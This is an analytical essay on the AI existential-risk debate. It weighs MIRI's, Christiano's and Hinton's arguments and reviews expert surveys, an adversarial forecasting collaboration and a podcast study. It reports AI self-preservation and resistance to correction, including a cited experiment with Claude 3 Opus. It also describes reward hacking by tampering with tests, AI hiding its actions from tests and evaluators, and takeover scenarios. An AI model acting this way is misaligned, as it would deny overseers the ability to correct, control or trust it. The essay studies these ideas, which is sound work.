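MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to describe behaviour, without making any claim about feelings. A system is goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular result. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and no opponent can persuade it to play worse.

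MIRI argues that any system able to finish long tasks must keep going when its plans fail. Over a year-long engineering project, suppliers fail and designs don't work, so a system that gave up at each surprise would never finish. Customers will pay for systems that persist, and the leading companies are trying to build them.

Stockfish also shows a gap in the argument. It plays relentlessly but never tries to bribe its opponent or seize more computers, because its search covers only chess moves. Similarly, an AI could work persistently on a bridge design until Friday and then stop. Developers could also divide a large project into short jobs for many agents and have people check the results between jobs.

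That is a good reply to the claim that useful AI must have permanent goals. But checks take time, and a company that skips them may finish before its competitors. An agent with a Friday deadline could also have reason to evade its supervisors before then.

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

LeCun's plan to build an AI's objectives into its design doesn't fit today's models, which MIRI describes as "grown". Nobody can inspect a finished model and find its goals.

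Training can fail because developers reward the wrong thing, a failure of "outer alignment", or because they reward the right thing but the model learns to pursue something else, a failure of "inner alignment". MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem, and it illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it didn't make people care only about having descendants. People also evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An AI might likewise acquire aims that match its makers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has new options.

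Good behaviour may not reveal an AI's aims. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains a model to be honest and catches it lying less and less often. The researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* tells a similar story about an imaginary AI called Alex. Its developers train it to be competent at many tasks and to behave in ways that human evaluators find acceptable. Alex learns to make creative long-term plans and ends up trying to overthrow humanity, including its evaluators.

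However, evolution is a poor model of an AI developer. It has no foresight, whereas a developer can test a half-trained model, change its data and train it again. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the comparison still holds in the respect that matters. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the interviewer raised a simpler objection, asking Soares why it isn't encouraging that today's chatbots mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with the evolutionary analogy.

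The analogy shows that a selection process can miss its target, but not how often AI training will miss or by how much. Developers also may not need to hit the target exactly. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book doesn't settle how hard this is. That seems right, and it is a serious gap in an argument for near-certain extinction.

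### Why most goals favour power

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. People with very different ambitions want money, for example. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith applies this idea, usually called "instrumental convergence", to AI. Power is useful for so many goals that a wide variety of advanced agents might have an incentive to seek it.

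Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off. If it chooses its actions only by their effect on the task, it will prefer preventing the shutdown to allowing it, as long as doing so leaves its chance of finishing above 10%. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is in this position.

MIRI extends the argument to attempts to correct the agent. If people change an agent's goal, it will usually achieve less of the original one, so it has reason to resist the change. It also has reason to collect resources, since they help it deal with obstacles it hasn't foreseen. People get hurt because they are in the way or need the same resources, and Soares said on Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect".

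But an agent with a reason to seek power can have a stronger reason not to. A coup is risky, and for most tasks it is easier to ask for permission. More importantly, developers try to train AIs to respect limits on how they pursue their goals, rather than picking those goals at random from all the possible ones. An agent whose aim is to help someone within the limits she sets has no reason to override her. If developers can instil such an aim and make it last, the argument for the fourth premise fails, even if most possible goals would give an agent reason to seek power. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the third.

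Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important (IABIED Resources)*, material connected with the book, cites a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. Its writers say they had predicted such resistance for well over a decade. A critic in the comments objects to a habit of dismissing contrary evidence on the ground that today's language models are too stupid for their behavior to count. The complaint is fair, because a model's cooperation should be evidence about superintelligence if its resistance to correction is.

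### Why people might not correct the failure in time

None of this would matter much if people could notice a misaligned AI and switch it off. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports several reasons Christiano gave in Toronto for doubting that they will do so. An AI can recognise a test and change its behaviour to suit, so a good result may be a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. AI might also go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, faster than most governments pass a law.

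Companies that see the danger may keep going because they expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Christiano is especially worried that the United States will decide further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. It would then have to choose between continuing development it considers dangerous and stopping while the adversary continues. In his interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

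A hostile AI could also make it hard for people to act together, so it wouldn't have to defeat everyone at once. Christiano suggests that it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing its power.

The main reason for optimism is that an AI able to cause a small disaster will probably come before one able to take over the world. A small disaster would alarm people, and defenders would have AI of their own. According to Lawfare, the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open include whether a misaligned AI would win and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

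Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a moderate strategy that relies on such warnings. Its supporters would improve safety step by step and wait to decide on stronger measures until the danger is closer and easier to understand. According to the review, MIRI compares this to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid and doesn't expect a clear enough warning. People will have many chances to learn from small disasters if the research loop takes 20 years, but they may have none if it takes one.

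### Why one failure could be final

People have made most technologies safe by learning from their failures. After boilers exploded and aeroplanes crashed, engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. MIRI points out that AI developers work in the same way, through repeated attempts and corrections. This method requires that people can still make corrections after a failure, and they will not be able to if an AI takes control and resists every attempt to change it.

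MIRI therefore uses the term "first critical try" for the first time people depend on the good behaviour of an AI that could defeat them. Tests on weaker systems can't reproduce that situation. Similarly, if a candidate has power only in a board game and knows he is being watched, his behaviour doesn't show whether he would abuse great power.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling AI to landing a probe on another planet. Adler explains in a review of the book that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before the craft gets there, and that a small oversight can destroy it, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. But a space agency that loses a probe can pay for another.

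This is why people who hold the Threat view aren't reassured by the history of electricity, jet engines or self-driving cars. In each case people survived the failures and could try again, and none of these technologies had a reason to stop them. This history is strong evidence that people are good at correcting recoverable mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they will avoid an unrecoverable one.

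In the comments on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one participant says critics almost always answer that researchers can experiment and learn from earlier failures. Researchers can do this, but the two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn will still apply to the first AI that could win against humans. A great deal will apply if that AI differs only slightly from one they have already managed to control, but very little may apply if a fast research loop has changed its design and abilities many times since anyone last checked.

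The finality of a failure makes a given risk much worse and weakens one common argument that the risk is small. But it isn't evidence of how probable the failure is, and the argument for that still depends on the five premises.

### Different reasons for alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the third premise and on the lack of a second try. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so the argument depends little on which company builds it or when. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable.

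Hinton's argument starts from the difference in ability between people and superintelligence. Field reports that Hinton compared supervising superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. For most of his career, he had assumed it would be good for neural networks to surpass people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

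His comparison makes the problem vivid but isn't enough to prove the argument. As LeCun points out, politicians direct people cleverer than themselves all the time. They can do so partly because their advisers are human too, with careers to protect and laws to obey. The third and fourth premises address whether anything similar will restrain AI.

Christiano used to be more hopeful. Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off gradually and that people would make it safe. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) gives two reasons for his alarm. One is that AI could take over the research that improves AI. He thinks that within six months of this research being fully automated, AI might make more algorithmic progress than researchers have made since they invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade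 ago.

The other is the way companies train agents. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, whether or not it helps. If a company rewards an agent whenever the software it repairs passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by fixing the fault or by tampering with the tests. Training encourages the tampering if the grader doesn't notice it. Christiano fears that agents trained in this way will pursue goals that merely coincide with reward, and that they will hide what they have done, seek resources and undermine human control to achieve them. He thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility.

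In his Toronto lectures that November, he combined these reasons in his warning of a takeover within three years. He and Hinton, Field reports, regard training on human ratings, the method Christiano helped invent, as a temporary fix for this problem.

An agent that cheats on a test won't necessarily try to take over the world, though. If it pursues only high marks, it may do nothing worse than produce bad software, which customers will complain about and companies have every reason to fix. Christiano told Patel that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But developers can train away only the cheating they catch, and a more capable agent is better at avoiding detection. MIRI warns that penalising a model's dangerous-looking thoughts can make them harder to detect. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence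 under control. He hopes that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion, which means relying on them before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he doesn't treat catastrophe as the default. In his September statement he put the risk at 15% over three years, which he called a subjective belief with no precise model behind it. He wants companies to stop training larger and smarter models for now, while they and governments build the means to slow down again later. He joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose work he fears, because he thinks it could still reduce the risk significantly.

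## What studies of the two camps found

Narayanan and Christiano have spent years on their arguments, so what divides them may not be what divides most people who take a side. Researchers have therefore studied larger groups by surveying AI experts, having sceptics and worried experts argue with each other for eight weeks, and using AI models to analyse hundreds of podcast interviews.

### Two sets of beliefs

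Severin Field (not the Field who reported on Hinton's lecture) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two sets of beliefs that closely resemble the Tool view and the Threat view. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from the most common objections to AI safety work in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

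People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, an outlook Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Overall, 37% agreed with the statement about tools and 51% with the one about drives.

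Field found correlations between experts' answers, but that doesn't mean experts divide neatly into two camps. Field didn't run a formal analysis to sort them into groups, and many held a mixture of views. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Those two views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

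The sample has weaknesses too. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and only about one in ten replied. Those who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. The safety researchers stood out most. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. But most of these safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and there were very few of them, apparently only seven, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh.

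### Does ignorance explain the difference?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence (the idea that power is useful for most goals) fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) By the same measure, 47% knew the alignment problem, 23% knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), and 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

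Specialists often don't know one another's jargon, so these figures are less embarrassing for the experts than they look. More than 40% were just as unfamiliar with "Markov random fields" and "empirical risk minimization", which are ordinary terms in parts of machine learning. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is one of the main conclusions of the argument from instrumental convergence.

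Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation is only −0.23, which means that familiarity is associated with about 5% of the variation in answers. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But that first group was only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, so the 15% represents about four of them.

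Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. But people's views could easily determine what they read, since those who worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger than those who think the worry is silly. Some of the correlation could also come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks because that is their job. The sample is so small that even seven of them make a difference.

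An experiment within the survey gives a little evidence about the direction. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The respondents then rated the nine statements again, and their views barely changed, whichever passage they had read. If scepticism were mainly due to ignorance, one might have expected the warnings to change views more. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn a field. Only 87 people continued past it, roughly 20 for each passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

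The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, had already run a more demanding study in 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that 169 people took part between June and October, 89 of them experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had persuaded the other much.

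Ignorance could still have been the explanation. In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI before and had to divide their attention between AI and a dozen other questions. A second project, which the institute ran that April and May, offers a better test because it covered only AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the second project an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI risk. The concerned participants were all experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement,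 many of whose members worry about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the project in 2025.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end.

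| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will exceed people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
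| Year when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell modestly, from 25% to 20%, and partly because of outside events. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. It isn't unusual for such projects to end without one side persuading the other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations said someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

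Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This tests the ignorance theory much better than a five-minute reading does. People can evidently learn the case for worrying about AI in detail and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

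Ignorance may still play a part among AI experts in general. The researchers chose these sceptics because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group, and anyone who was easy to persuade may already have changed their mind during several months of argument in 2022. A typical academic in Field's survey, who had never heard of instrumental convergence, might have changed their view more.

Different expectations about the near future explained little of the gap, though the groups did differ on some questions. The researchers estimated that resolving one of the best questions they found, whose answer is due by 2030, would close only about 5% of it. In the 2022 tournament, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

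Expectations about the long term mattered much more. Rosenberg and colleagues list four questions on which the groups disagreed: how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant fields, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. Three of these closely match premises in the case for the Threat view. The other, the difficulty of killing everyone, is an extra obstacle that the sceptics took seriously.

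The forecasts also quantify the Tool view. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but expected people to remain the main force in the world until 2450. That seems to leave about 350 years in which AI is better than people at most mental work but people are still in charge. The researchers don't have a full explanation for this gap. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

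### How much did the groups agree about the next thousand years?

Most surprisingly, the groups gave similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this as one of the project's most thought-provoking findings, because it means even some sceptics see a real chance of eventual catastrophe.

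But the long-term question covered more outcomes than the main one, as well as more years. For the main question, Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the population stays below a million for at least a million years or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year for as long. The question about the next thousand years also included misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing human wellbeing to less than 4 out of 10. A sceptic might give a higher figure because of the longer period or the broader definition. The two medians don't separate these effects, so they don't establish that the groups disagree only about dates.

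The dates have a similar problem. Participants had to say when they would agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force" in the world. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a summary of the project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether this would include people deferring to AI advisers who really do represent their interests, or gradually turning themselves into artificial minds. Two people with the same expectations about how powerful AI will be could give dates centuries apart if only one of them counts deferring to trusted AI advisers as displacement. The researchers noted that not all participants would regard displacement as bad.

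Greenblatt also objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The project's definition of an existential catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves everyone alive and comfortable, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% reflects disagreement about death and collapse rather than loss of control. The project's closest measure of disagreement about losing control is the pair of dates, and people may have interpreted that question differently.

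### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of the remaining explanation, that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the past arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents.

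Both groups could accept that the world usually changes slowly and that our ancestors probably helped to wipe out the mammoths. They disagreed about which of these precedents is the better guide to advanced AI, and gathering facts about the present or defining terms won't settle that. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. The case for the Threat view is such an argument, so someone who shares the sceptics' outlook may discount it heavily without being able to name a false premise.

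Loyalty or temperament could also be involved. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information, though it might be conformity. The sceptics also spent more time on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so this is speculation.

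The project's choice of participants is a more serious limitation than the guesswork about personality. With 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed the medians. Nearly all the sceptics were professional generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so some of the differences may have more to do with how the two professions think than with AI. A superforecaster who starts from the usual rate of change is using a method that has worked in past tournaments. A project that matched sceptical AI researchers with worried ones might find different starting points.

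### What podcast guests contradict each other about

In the September 2026 version of their study, Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and people from the technology industry. AI models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

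On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same person, and used the models to check the remaining 9,182 for conflicts. They counted a pair as a conflict only if one person couldn't hold both conclusions. The models classified 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as conflicts, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about human relationships.

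The models then searched for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. For example, if two people disagree about whether to take an umbrella because they disagree about whether it will rain, the root disagreement is about the rain.

Koçak and colleagues compared the share of clashes rooted in each type of premise with a base rate, the share expected if clashes fell on premises at random. A raw count would be misleading because guests state far more facts than definitions and so have more chances to clash over facts.

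| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Base rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Present and past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

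Causes are the largest category, but forecasts are the most contentious relative to how often they come up. Forecasts make up more than twice their expected share of root disagreements, while facts about the present and past make up half their expected share. Few root disagreements are about definitions, mainly because few premises are. The share for definitions is slightly below the base rate, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the study doesn't show that guests clash over definitions less than expected.

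The ranking depends partly on how the categories are drawn. The abstract of an earlier version of the study by Koçak and colleagues lists only four kinds of premise: definitional, factual, causal and moral. Counting forecasts as factual claims raises facts to about 45% of the roots, ahead of causes. That is still slightly below their combined base rate of 49%, so it remains true that guests clash unusually often over facts about the future but not over facts in general.

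Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal story, and they describe the result as a contest between "design" and "emergence". Twelve speakers told the most common pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Ten told the most common optimistic story, in which no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger is human misuse. Five made LeCun's argument that machines lack the drives that evolution gave us. The optimists include people who think superintelligence is far off and people who think it would be safe, and a pessimist would need a different reply to each.

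### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, of which three were roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. Developers will build systems as smart as a cat first and add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving until they modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
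- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks many groups will build advanced AI, so good systems can be used against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe would leave nobody a second chance to use them.
- **A factual claim.** LeCun thinks countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy denies that this pattern applies to a disaster from which there is no recovery.

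The other four disagreements depend on the forecast. They concern whether step-by-step safeguards are enough, whether developers can reliably build in a rule such as "obey humans", whether improving AI also makes it safer, and whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues observe that both men treat extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree about current facts.

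This breakdown is useful because it replaces slogans with questions that people could investigate. But the label "factual" is doubtful. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept that countermeasures followed earlier breakthroughs and that extinction is permanent. They disagree about whether the past is a good guide to this case, much as the forecasters disagreed about slow change and the extinction of mammoths. If the models often labelled such questions as factual, the true share for present and past facts is below 19%.

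The same problem affects the comparison between the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky. The models identified a factual disagreement about whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content. Koçak and colleagues comment that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim counts as evidence, and acknowledge that their five categories have no separate place for such disagreements. This gap is important because trust in theoretical arguments was one of the main differences between the sceptics and the concerned participants in 2023.

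### The low figure for definitions

The finding that definitions make up only 4% of root disagreements may understate how much of the dispute is about words. The method counts a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, so it could miss cases where they use a word in different senses and are therefore making claims about different propositions. These speakers may appear to agree or, if the models don't notice the difference in meaning, to disagree about a fact or a cause.

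LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, apply different standards of control. A person could believe both that gradual development and countermeasures make the risks manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. By the study's own test, the models arguably shouldn't have counted the two men's conclusions as a conflict. But the models identified seven disagreements, none of which was about the definition of "control" or "safety".

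Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about more than terminology. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, whereas LeCun puts the chance below 1%. But the two conclusions that the models compared don't reflect this difference.

Speakers also tend to leave their definitions unstated. Across the whole podcast, the models had to infer 39.7% of definitional premises, compared with 9.1% of factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises. That helps, but a model will recover a definition only if the argument seems to need it, and a guest who says "AI is a tool" may never say which systems he means. The models also worked from summaries of the interviews. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they compared the arguments with the summaries,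 so they couldn't have noticed a definition that a summary had left out.

Some of the written answers in Field's survey suggest how this could happen. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that people assume the warnings are "exclusively about LLMs". The first expert is describing today's chatbots and the second is worried about something else, so they could argue about whether "AI" has goals without realizing that they agree about ChatGPT.

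Deciding which disagreements are roots and which follow from them adds more uncertainty. Andreessen regards untestable claims as speculation, and the models treated this definitional disagreement with Yudkowsky as a consequence of the two men's factual disagreement about whether the claims are testable. But they could equally disagree about the facts because they have different ideas of what counts as a test. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final decision about whether a disagreement was a root in 72.5% of cases, so many of these decisions were close.

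Two findings also suggest that the true figure isn't far higher. First, the method finds more disagreements over definitions when they are more prominent. In the debate about human relationships, where people argue over what a genuine connection is, definitions made up 10.4% of roots, although that sample was small. Second, Koçak and colleagues take a high share of pairs without a direct conflict as a sign that the sides are making claims about different things, and that share was 74% on relationships but only 18% on existential risk. The 4% is best treated as a minimum, but even if the real figure were three times as high, definitions would still be well behind causes and forecasts.

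All these percentages describe one podcast, whose host chooses the guests. The 7,526 conflicts come from 193 conclusions, so a guest who made several arguments counts many times. The intervals in the table account for this repetition, but not for how Fridman's guests may differ from other people. A study of public statements also can't show what convinced the people who made them.

### The role of values

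The podcast study gives little support to the common assumption that "doomers" and "optimists" want different things. Values made up 11.1% of root disagreements about existential risk, which is less than their base rate. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, so they could have missed some value conflicts, but they found plenty on other topics. Values made up 29.6% of root disagreements about human relationships. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, reports that 80% of conversations with the product make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute such results but thinks real human contact is preferable anyway.

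Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support. Its participants had weeks to discover a moral conflict, but the researchers traced their disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs. This support is weaker than it appears because the project set out to explain why people gave different probabilities, and how much someone dislikes a catastrophe has no logical bearing on how probable it is. The project was also unlikely to reveal disagreements about what to do between people who shared the same forecast.

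It did show that people with very different forecasts can want similar things. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. In a world of eight billion people, even the median sceptic's 0.12% chance of extinction is equivalent to an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. A person can therefore reject the Threat view's forecast and still support some of the precautions its holders recommend.

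But people who volunteer to spend 80 hours thinking about human extinction probably care about it more than most. Others may be more willing to accept a small risk to get AI's benefits. Field asked respondents when people should build AGI, which is partly a question about values. Those who answered "soon" rated the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who answered "never" rated it 1.8.

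People may see less reason to wait because they trust the off switch. But someone who badly wants AGI, or who dislikes the idea of it, may also find it easier to believe whatever supports that wish. Values would then matter more than the 11% figure suggests, because their influence would appear in the data as disagreement about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of people's beliefs about AI comes from motives instead of arguments. To isolate the effect of values, researchers would need to find people who agree about the size of the risk and ask them whether AI's benefits would justify taking it.

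## How each side reads what AI has done so far

In the podcast study, facts about the past and present made up only about half their expected share of root disagreements. The events of 2026 are a good check on that finding because they gave both sides many new facts to argue about. AI helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, and a group of AI agents broke into another company's computers. The two sides mostly accept that these things happened but disagree about what the events show, though a few questions of fact remain.

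### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the equations for moving fluids, and a month later it released 706 more results.

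Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared news of its proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium couldn't be used in a standard bomb, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade would be done. On this reading, the proof shows a general ability to solve hard problems, one that happened to appear first in mathematics.

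Williams also gives the opposite reading, that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Tool view offers a possible reason. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress wherever a computer can check the answer, and a Lean proof is the extreme case because the checker rejects every wrong step without taking up anyone's time. No program can check a wedding plan that way. Alpöge's work with Claude also fits their picture of people using AI, though less well if Claude supplied most of the ideas.

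Both readings are easy to produce after the event, so it helps to look at what people expected beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters whether anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. They gave it a 10% chance. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. One miss at 10% doesn't show poor forecasting, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But anyone who had said 50% gave the actual outcome five times the probability, and superforecasters made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 project. This is modest evidence that sceptics underrate how fast AI's abilities grow, though not about whether people can control those abilities.

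It also isn't clear that AI did something here that people couldn't. Months earlier, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared with colleagues a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI has matched the best human work on this problem but not surpassed it.

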